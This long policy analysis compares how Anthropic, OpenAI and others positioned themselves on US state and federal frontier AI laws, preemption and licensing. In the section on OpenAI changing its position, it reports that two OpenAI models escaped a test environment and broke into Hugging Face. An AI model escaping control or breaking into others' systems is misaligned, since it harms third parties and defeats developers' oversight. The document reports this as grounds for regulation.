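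Newsom probably would not have signed the June version either. It was stricter than the final bill he rejected, and it selected models by size in almost the same way, so his stated objection would have applied to both. Anthropic's full list of changes would not have met that objection, since it kept the focus on large models and would have let the agency narrow it further. His real reasons may have been different. If he was mostly worried about the industry's opposition, a clear request from Anthropic to sign might have helped, and Amodei had more than five weeks after his letter to make one.

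Anthropic did better on direction than OpenAI, Google and Meta in August, but in July it had asked for weaker enforcement and fewer duties. It gave up little by giving the bill qualified approval, since it already had the kind of protocol the bill required. Because of the veto, its involvement did not produce a stronger law. The bill did well on reach, mostly because of provisions that Anthropic had tried to remove or had not asked for.

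## Why did the labs back disclosure and audit laws after SB 1047 failed?

The state laws that followed SB 1047 were milder, and the leading labs already did most of what these laws required. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious accidents, but it gives no official the power to keep a dangerous model off the market. New York adopted a similar law three months later, and Illinois followed in July 2026 with a version that added yearly audits. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a few days before the final votes. OpenAI tried to stop it, supported it once it was law, and by August 2026 was asking California to strengthen it.

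### What SB 53 requires

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, his expert group recommended a policy of "trust but verify", which SB 53 implements by requiring disclosure. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 1047. Most of its duties apply only to companies that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

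Such a company has to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it tests for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it protects its models from theft and how it uses outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

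When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't specify what result would be bad enough to stop the release. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Officials have no power to act on these summaries, but this is probably the most useful duty for someone worried about recursive self-improvement, because officials might otherwise know nothing about models that never reach the public.

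| | SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous models | No release, and almost no other use, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No limit on release or use |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Outside checks | Audits from 2026 | None required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
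| Large cloud customers | Identity checks | No checks |
| Fines | $10 million for a first violation on a $100 million model, but only after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |
| Court orders | Injunctions over any violation | None in the enforcement clause |

The fines are easier to impose than those in SB 1047, but they are small. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could face one.

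SB 53 is close to the law Anthropic had asked for in July 2024. It lets developers largely decide what their frameworks contain, and it penalises them mainly for having no framework, or for ignoring or lying about the one they have. It also gives them 15 days to report an incident, which Anthropic had sought but failed to get in 2024, and it leaves out the customer checks Anthropic had opposed. But it creates no liability after a catastrophe, which was the other half of Anthropic's proposal.

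Most of these duties were familiar to the labs. The legislature found that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, though some reported too little or too inconsistently. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) said the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already followed. But the law added a penalty for breaking or misrepresenting a promise. It also added protections for whistleblowers, though these cover only employees whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents.

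### Who supported SB 53, and when

Anthropic announced its support for SB 53 on 8 September 2025. According to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the Senate had passed an earlier version in May and the Assembly had made its last amendments on 5 September, so the company knew the text it was endorsing. The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September, and the Senate gave it final approval the next day by 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

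SB 1047 had passed the Senate by almost the same margin, so the legislature probably did not need Anthropic's help to pass a weaker bill. Newsom had been the main obstacle in 2024. He had commissioned the report behind SB 53, which gave him a reason to sign the bill whatever the labs said, and he signed it on 29 September. No public evidence shows whether Anthropic's endorsement influenced him. The endorsement was much clearer than Amodei's letter about SB 1047, because it plainly asked California to pass the bill.

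Anthropic mainly argued that without a law, labs with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals. SB 53 only partly prevents this, because a company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It then has to comply only with the weaker version. Publicity might still deter some companies, since journalists and rivals would notice the change.

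In its endorsement, Anthropic also asked that developers give more detail about their tests and safeguards, warned that the compute threshold might miss some powerful models, and said regulators should be able to update the rules. The last request was a change from 2024, when the company wanted the state agency to be able only to raise the threshold. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions each year, but the legislature has to adopt them.

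OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, instead asked Newsom on 11 August 2025 to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it had joined one of two other schemes (*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, 2025). The first was the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments linked to the EU's AI Act. The second was a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for dangers to national security. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code and was already working with the federal centre.

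Lehane had a reasonable point about testing, since a state can't easily run evaluations that depend on classified information. He also said the European code already had requirements similar to many that California was considering, so duplicating them would add paperwork without making anyone safer. But his proposal would have left California with little to enforce. If a company had signed the code and then ignored it, the attorney general would have had to rely on European officials to act. A federal testing agreement could have omitted both a published framework and incident reports.

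SB 53 contains a much narrower version of this idea. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal standard in place of the state's incident-reporting rules, but only if that standard is at least as strict. Signing the European code does not count as a substitute. A company that breaks an accepted federal standard also breaks California's law.

The trade groups and investors who had fought SB 1047 mostly lobbied in private this time. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that they were telling Wiener's office the bill would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and add to a patchwork of state laws. These complaints were milder than those of 2024, as one would expect with a milder bill.

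OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A year later, the company listed SB 53 among the laws it "has supported". Calvin, who worked on the bill for the campaign group Encode, called this "a little funny".

### New York weakened its bill and Illinois added audits

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was a harder test for Anthropic, because the legislature's version was stronger than SB 53. Both houses passed it on 12 June 2025, three months before California's final votes. It covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computation to train advanced models. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* notes that the bill would have barred these companies from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", much as SB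 1047 would have.

Anthropic took no official position on the bill, but its co-founder Jack Clark wrote on X that its definitions were too broad, that 72 hours was too little time to report an incident, and that fines posed a real risk to smaller companies. TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* reported that state senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the sponsors, replied that the criticism "misses the mark" because he had designed the bill not to apply to small companies. Google, OpenAI and Meta did not respond to the outlet's questions. Clark may have been right that the definitions were vague. But his point about small companies was weak, given the $100 million threshold, and it resembled the campaign of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that called the bill "an eviction notice" for New York's startups.

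Governor Kathy Hochul used the following months to renegotiate the bill. Her first offer was almost word for word SB 53, according to the political magazine City & State (2025), and the final agreement used the Californian law as its base, with a few changes to strengthen it. She complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). The ban on releasing dangerous models apparently did not survive the rewrite, since SB 53 has nothing like it.

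The law that Hochul signed in December 2025 is still stricter than California's in some ways. From January 2027, developers must report an incident within 72 hours and pay a registration fee to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Clark's objection to the 72-hour deadline evidently failed. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support when Hochul signed the law. Anthropic had criticised the bill before the governor weakened it.

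OpenAI and Anthropic openly took opposite sides in Illinois in April 2026. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from liability for catastrophes, including those that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people. The protection would have covered developers that had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI said the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic's head of state government relations called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic supported SB 3261, which required safety and child-protection plans and made developers liable for some harms to children.

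This is Anthropic's clearest disagreement with a rival over state law. Any frontier developer, including Anthropic, would have benefited greatly from protection from liability for catastrophes, so Anthropic stood to lose by opposing it. But experts told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass anyway, so Anthropic's opposition may have changed nothing.

A month later both companies testified for SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law uses SB 53's thresholds and New York's 72-hour deadline. From January 2028, every large developer must also hire an independent auditor each year to check its compliance with the law, and must publish an edited version of the report. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts the fines at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and describes Illinois as the only one of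 the three states to require an audit. According to some other accounts, though, New York's law kept a requirement for a single audit when a developer first qualifies.

The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company has kept its own promises. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, helped shape the bill. He told Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, that a company could follow its framework fully, pass the audit and still release something dangerous. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) adds that several frameworks contain promises too vague to audit, such as a statement that the company "may also solicit external expert input". Such an audit could also encourage companies to promise less, because vague commitments are easier to keep.

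Lawmakers amended SB 315 after suggestions from several parties, including Anthropic, the Secure AI Project, the state's emergency agency and Senate Republicans. The amendments pushed the main deadline back from 2027 to 2028, but also added requirements for the frameworks and made large developers pay fees. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) does not specify who asked for which change, so readers cannot credit or blame Anthropic for the delay or the additions.

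Trade groups including TechNet, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress objected to the audits in the Illinois bill, arguing that no standards or certified auditors existed yet. Google, xAI and Meta did not immediately comment when the bill passed the House. It passed the Senate 52–5 and the House unanimously. The support of two leading labs probably made it harder for the trade groups to claim that frontier developers couldn't cope with an audit. In New York, where neither lab had endorsed the original bill when it passed, Hochul cut the requirements back. Two states are a small sample, and Illinois legislators had also seen another year of AI progress, but this is the best evidence from the states that a lab's backing may have helped a stronger rule survive. If so, OpenAI deserves some of the credit as well.

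### OpenAI changes its position

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Politico reported that the break-in did not trigger California's SB 53, which had been in force for more than six months. This is because the law counts loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to one, as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. It counts a model deceiving its developer only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI disclosed the break-in although SB 53 did not require it to.

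On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend the law. Developers would have to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. They would also have to strengthen their own cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web called OpenAI the first major lab to ask for changes to the law, but Anthropic had already listed improvements in its endorsement. OpenAI's request was more specific and would have extended the law to unreleased models. It was also closely tailored to OpenAI's recent accident. The monitoring duty would not have covered a model that sabotaged its own developer's research without affecting another organisation.

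OpenAI went further on 9 September, when Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI systems' growing role in AI research "demands more than voluntary commitments". He called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do and urged Congress to pass them before it adjourned. Until then, he wanted states to adopt similar safeguards that Congress could later write into federal law, a strategy OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". A year earlier, he had asked California to defer to federal and European schemes.

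He also endorsed four California bills:

- **SB 813** would set up a process for choosing and regulating independent organisations that assess AI risks.
- **AB 1405** would make AI auditors register and meet standards of independence.
- **SB 1119** would require age checks, audits and other protections for young people who use companion chatbots.
- **AB 1864** would make companies that synthesise genes follow federal screening standards, to make biological attacks harder.

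Lehane admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills. A syndicated report carried by NDTV said the company had also lobbied against some of them. OpenAI backed all four only after both houses had passed them, though its support could still have influenced Newsom. SB 813 and AB 1405 mainly regulate the assessors, and AB 1864 puts its costs on gene-synthesis companies. Only SB 1119 would clearly impose new duties on OpenAI's own products, and the company had already built some of its protections into ChatGPT.

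The August request was potentially more expensive. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But OpenAI had already started paying for them, and a legal duty would have made its competitors pay too.

SB 813 and AB 1405 may matter more to a pessimist than their modest contents suggest, because a government that wanted to approve models before release would need qualified, independent assessors. SB 1047 would have required rules for auditors from the start. SB 53 left those rules out, so the two later bills would restore some of what California lost with the veto.

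### Does disclosure lead to stricter rules?

Amodei argued that disclosure laws would produce the evidence for stricter ones, and Illinois offers some support for this. Wisor told legislators there that three leading companies had reported, in their own safety evaluations, that their models could give meaningful help with building a biological weapon. A sponsor of the Illinois bill also pointed to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had said was too dangerous to release publicly. Illinois then passed a stricter law than California's.

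It is hard to credit SB 53 with this, because companies were publishing safety evaluations before it existed. The Hugging Face break-in, which led OpenAI to ask for tougher rules, was also disclosed voluntarily. Much of what the state collects under the law is confidential. Incident reports and summaries on internal models are exempt from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services is not due to start publishing anonymised annual incident reports until 2027. Officials could pass individual reports to the legislature sooner.

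A disclosure law can also become the standard that later bills have to match. Hochul used SB 53 to replace a stronger bill. Illinois kept its audits despite a complaint from Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups, that they broke a principle of "three states all following the same framework". Lehane says that harmonising state rules "does not mean freezing requirements in place", but a company that wants every state to have the same rules has a reason to resist the first state that goes further. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Schweikert that these laws could lead to stronger ones or lock in a modest baseline for the long term.

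By late November 2026, California's SB 53 was the only one of the three frontier laws in force, and the lawyer Jonathan Tam noted that none of the stricter proposals in Congress had become law. SB 53's first year shows how much a disclosure law depends on its definitions, since California did not require a report when an AI system broke into another company.

Anthropic's positions on SB 53 and the Illinois liability bill favored regulation more than OpenAI's did, but its early criticism of the RAISE Act was closer to the trade groups' position. Backing SB 53 required little change from Anthropic, since the law mostly described what the company already did. The best evidence that its support had an effect is that the Illinois audits survived, though OpenAI backed them too. The laws do some good by creating demand for auditors and giving officials some view into unreleased models, but none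 of them clearly lets anyone stop a model.

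## Have the labs defended state AI laws or traded them away?

Congress could override the laws in California, New York and Illinois with a single statute. Lawmakers and the White House have tried several times since the spring of 2025 to override state AI laws, but Congress had not passed any measure doing so by early December 2026. Anthropic lobbied against the first attempt and later said it would accept preemption only if the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposals. OpenAI and Google asked for preemption early on, and OpenAI later proposed building a federal law from the state laws.

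### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz led an effort to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Republicans attached the measure to a large budget bill and offered no federal rules on frontier AI in exchange. Under the Senate version, states would have lost funding if they enforced AI regulations (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*).

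Anthropic lobbied members of Congress to vote against the moratorium, according to two unnamed people cited in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). The company declined to comment. The lobbying angered White House staff, who also complained that Anthropic had hired several former Biden officials. Most other technology companies were trying to win the new administration's favour at the time.

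In June 2025, Amodei argued publicly that AI was changing too fast for a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, and that a freeze without a federal law would leave the country with no rules at all. But CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he wanted states to pass narrow disclosure rules that would defer to a future federal standard, which could preempt them. The standard he had in mind was close to what Anthropic already published about its own models, so he would have given up state authority for fairly little.

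OpenAI and Google wanted preemption sooner. In comments to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI bills and offered voluntary cooperation with the federal government in return. Google asked the administration to support preemption of state laws on frontier models. OpenAI took the same approach that August, when it asked Newsom to have California accept European or federal commitments in place of its own rules.

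The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium, adopting an amendment from the Republican Marsha Blackburn. Anthropic can't claim much credit for such a lopsided result. Albergotti had predicted its lobbying would make little difference because the measure already faced serious obstacles in Congress and the courts. The company might have swayed someone in the weeks before the vote, when the outcome was less certain, but no public evidence shows it did.

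### Pressure without a statute

House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, with a plan to put preemption of state AI laws in the annual defence bill (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Trump supported them, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*), but this attempt also failed.

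On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president can't repeal state AI laws by order, so this order puts pressure on states to drop them. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considers "onerous". States with laws on that list would lose access to part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme.

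The pressure had some effect in Colorado, whose 2024 AI Act mainly dealt with automated decisions about people's jobs, loans and housing. Elon Musk's frontier AI company, xAI, sued to block the act on 9 April 2026. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case and the state agreed to pause enforcement. According to Jung, a court then blocked enforcement completely. In May, before any court had ruled on the merits, Colorado replaced the act with a milder law based on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which Butler directs, complains in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that the new law removed important testing requirements.

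A bill much closer to frontier safety failed in Utah. HB 286, by the Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate.

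On 20 March 2026 the White House published an AI framework that it wanted Congress to enact. It would preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" (Lennett 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). States could still enforce general laws, such as those protecting children and consumers, and decide how their own agencies use AI. But they could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" (Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). The White House also opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules and preferred industry-led standards. Frontier developers would therefore have been freed from state safety laws without becoming subject to a comparable federal law.

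### The first real offer

Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. It was the first of these proposals to offer substantial safety rules in exchange for preemption. The Institute for Law & AI says that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support preemption, and that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities helped persuade Trahan.

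The draft would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years (quoted in Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). States could still have regulated what happens once a model is in use. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. These duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

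DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace all three state frontier laws. Trahan's office told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that it would "federalize" them. The draft would also have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

Two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Unions and consumer groups attacked the preemption clause, and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. Brad Carson, who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

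### Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills. They put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July. Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) says that no state may "adopt or enforce" any rule that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- **Transparency** covers what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, their tests and their safety plans.
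- **Auditing** covers any outside assessment of how developers handle those risks.
- **Incident reporting** covers accidents, security breaches and other events that bear on catastrophic harm.

The clause bans enforcing rules as well as adopting them, which suggests it would block existing state laws, although the word "new" could suggest they would survive. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the clause's targets.

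This clause is narrower than the one in June. A state could apparently still ban the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, as SB 1047 would have done, because a ban is not disclosure, auditing or reporting. But the state couldn't make the developer prove to an outsider that its model was safe. It probably couldn't set up a licensing system either, because the definition of auditing includes any certification or "other approval" that a developer needs before it trains or releases a model.

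Section 9 also has no expiry date, so the July text would keep states out of these areas until Congress changed the law. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that in December 2026 Fiefia was still criticising the bill for a three-year freeze. That three-year limit was in the June draft.

States could also lose their laws months before the federal duties began, because Section 9 does not delay preemption, while developers would have a year to publish their safety plans and arrange their first audits. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that works on auditing, praised the bill but asked for state laws to remain in force until their replacements were ready.

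The second gap is in coverage, because the federal duties apply only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. Section 9 stops states from imposing duties on anyone who builds an AI model. As algorithms improve, a company could build a dangerous model below the threshold, and neither the federal law nor a state law could require it to publish a safety plan.

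The bill the country would get in exchange is still stronger than any of the three state laws. It keeps the heavy daily fines and lets state attorneys general help enforce them. The biggest developers would need a licensed outside body to judge continuously whether their safeguards were good enough, and the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders. Developers would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if no one was hurt. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would probably have counted, although it did not under SB 53.

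### Trahan's rewrite

On 19 November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline that turns Section 9(b) into floor preemption. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

To see the difference, suppose a state wants every large developer to undergo an audit every three months, and wants the auditor to judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate as well as whether it has kept its promises. The result depends on which proposal is in force:

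| Proposal | What happens to the state's audit law | Federal audits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moratorium, 2025 | The state can't enforce it for ten years, or loses federal money if it does | None |
| Executive Order 14365 | It stands unless a court blocks it, but the state risks a lawsuit and its broadband money | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Congress bars it as a rule on AI development | None |
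| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | The state can't apply it to development for three years | Every six months, for three years |
| Section 9(b), July 2026 | The state can't enforce it, with no end date | Every year, plus continuous assessment of the biggest developers |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | It survives if it is more protective | The federal audits also apply |

Under the June draft, the state might have saved part of its law by auditing only models already in use. Those audits would have missed the models a company keeps for its own research.

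The floor looks simple in this example because the state's audits are both more frequent and more thorough. Suppose instead that the state required an audit every three months but, unlike the federal bill, let developers hire firms in which they owned shares. Someone would have to decide whether a court should judge the state law's protections as a whole or compare the two laws clause by clause. A developer that disliked the audits could use the uncertainty to delay them.

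### What the labs asked for in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both published federal proposals within a week of the June draft, OpenAI first, on 2 June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) lists "reverse federalism" among OpenAI's proposals, and Lehane was still promoting the idea in September. It was friendlier to the states than OpenAI's 2025 position because it treated their laws as a draft of the national standard. The slogan leaves open whether states could still pass laws stricter than that standard.

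Anthropic (2026) set more specific conditions in its framework of 10 June, saying Congress should not preempt state law without a rigorous federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Those measures include tests for catastrophic risks, independent evaluation and some way to block or deter dangerous releases. Even then, Anthropic said, Congress should displace state law only in the areas it had chosen to regulate, such as testing, the licensing of evaluators and closely related reporting. It also said that courts should resolve doubtful cases in the states' favour and that complying with the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* quotes the company as calling this kind of preemption "surgical".

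This was much more than Amodei had asked for a year earlier, when a national disclosure standard would have been enough. Neither the White House framework nor the moratorium would come close to meeting Anthropic's test. The FRONTIER Act comes much closer, but the July text also seems to fall short. Anthropic wanted the rules to start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold, and to cover the risks of automated AI research, which the bill's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out.

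Anthropic was still offering a trade, though, and its terms would not always protect the states. If Congress passed a law that met Anthropic's standard, the state in the example above could lose its stricter audits, because testing and evaluation are among the areas Anthropic would let Congress take over. Anthropic also compares the federal law with its own framework instead of the strongest state law. Its framework gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, whereas New York and Illinois chose 72 hours. Congress could copy the 15-day deadline, satisfy Anthropic's condition on that point and override both states with a weaker rule. Butler's alternative avoids this problem because he wants Congress to match the strongest state protections.

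Anthropic's stance was also risky for the company in 2026. Reuters noted that it needed Trump's support to get its proposals through Washington and was preparing to go public. The government had already put it on a national security blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Demanding that Congress leave the states alone gave the administration another reason to be annoyed with it. Anthropic's later draft bill also has a preemption clause, which is better evidence of the deal it would accept.

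### One national standard or many state laws?

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google, argues that companies can't easily follow different rules in every state. By its count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. Its president, Matt Schruers, gives the example of online safety laws that make companies check users' ages while limiting the personal information they may keep to do it. He also thinks inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but most of this is extra tax revenue because it assumes companies would adopt AI faster.

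These arguments are much weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general. Very few of those 131 laws concern catastrophic risk. The three frontier laws are similar and mostly bind large companies, which can afford lawyers in three states.

A pessimist has a better reason to want federal law. California can't track chips across the country or negotiate with China, and a developer could move its training to Texas. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* adds that only the milder state proposals have become law. Someone who wants a halt would benefit from trading state laws for a federal power to stop a dangerous model.

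That deal is hard to get. Fiefia calls three years "a lifetime in AI", and Congress had gone longer than that since the release of GPT-4 without passing a frontier safety law. In the meantime, state laws give the public some protection. They also give legislators who care about safety bargaining power, because the industry wants one national standard. Those legislators can demand audits and emergency powers in exchange for preemption, as Trahan did. If Congress had passed the moratorium in 2025, companies would already have had what they wanted and much less reason to negotiate.

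Floor preemption reduces the danger of a bad bargain, because states could correct a weak federal law. It also gives the industry less reason to support a bill, since developers might still face stricter rules in several states. This may explain why Obernolte had not accepted Trahan's changes by the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she was considering going ahead without him. Amodei accepted a federal floor in an essay on 30 November.

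Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. They could pass Trahan's version in the House without Republican help, but would need some Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster and many more to override a veto. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Butler did not expect a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident of one either. Until Congress acts, the state laws and Trump's executive order remain in place. Fiefia, who won a seat in the Utah Senate after the White House helped defeat his bill, plans to introduce it again.

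Anthropic does well on direction, since it defended the states in 2025 while OpenAI and Google were asking for preemption, and it lost political goodwill by doing so. It probably had little effect on the 99–1 vote. On reach, it helped defend the states' bargaining power, but its own terms could still let Congress replace a stricter state rule with a weaker federal one.

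## Do the labs accept licensing and a government power to block models?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate to create a federal agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could withdraw the licence of any company that broke its safety standards. By June 2026 OpenAI wanted the government to test such systems before release but to let the developer decide whether to release them. Anthropic had asked mainly for disclosure for years, but by then it had proposed that governments should be able to block or deter dangerous releases.

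### How OpenAI and Anthropic changed places

Altman's proposal committed OpenAI to very little, because Congress had no licensing bill for the company to support. OpenAI then opposed SB 1047, a weaker bill that did not require licenses. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

Amodei gives two reasons for Anthropic's earlier preference for disclosure. The first is that most policymakers thought of AI as something like a consumer app or cryptocurrency, so disclosure laws, chip export controls and data on jobs "felt like all that was possible". The second, which Anthropic also gave over SB 1047, is that nobody knew which precautions would turn out to matter. He says Anthropic learned this from its own safety policy. If a company commits to a fixed list of requirements, he thinks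 it will very likely spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that matter little, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Legislatures are also much slower to rewrite laws than companies are to rewrite their own policies.

The political argument was probably right about Congress, but it is weaker for California, whose legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The argument that too little was known is a good reason to keep detailed technical rules out of a statute, but a weak reason to deny the government a power to block models. Congress could have created the power first and let an agency work out the standards as evidence came in. Amodei's 2026 proposal takes roughly this approach, leaving most testing methods to evaluators.

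He also describes Anthropic's record generously. His essay says the company helped to pass New York's RAISE Act, but Anthropic expressed support only after the governor had weakened the bill.

Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking abilities alarmed Washington in the spring of 2026, led Amodei to conclude that "the risks are clearly here" and that disclosure was no longer enough. According to Anthropic, the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

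### Three plans in six weeks

OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026, and Anthropic published its framework on 10 June. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a personal manifesto on 14 July. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the three chief executives "basically agree on a rough regulatory framework". They agree that outsiders should test frontier models before public release, but not on what should happen when a model does badly.

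Amodei wants governments to block or reverse the release of AI models that fail to meet high safety standards. He compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration's role in certifying a new type of airliner before airlines can carry passengers in it. Anthropic's framework, published with the essay, is less strict than this comparison suggests.

The framework would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each company would have to test its models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It would publish a report on the risks every six months. It would also have to hire an evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would get the unedited report and access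 to the company's most capable models, then publish a review saying whether it agreed with the company about the level of risk.

Anthropic does not recommend one particular way to give the government a blocking power. It offers "a range of options" and says lawmakers could start with a lighter one. In the version it describes most fully, a government agency could act in any of these cases:

- The company has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
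- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then fine the company, stop it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Fines for failing to test or report would rise with the company's worldwide revenue, so they would be far higher than the $1 million maximum in California's SB 53.

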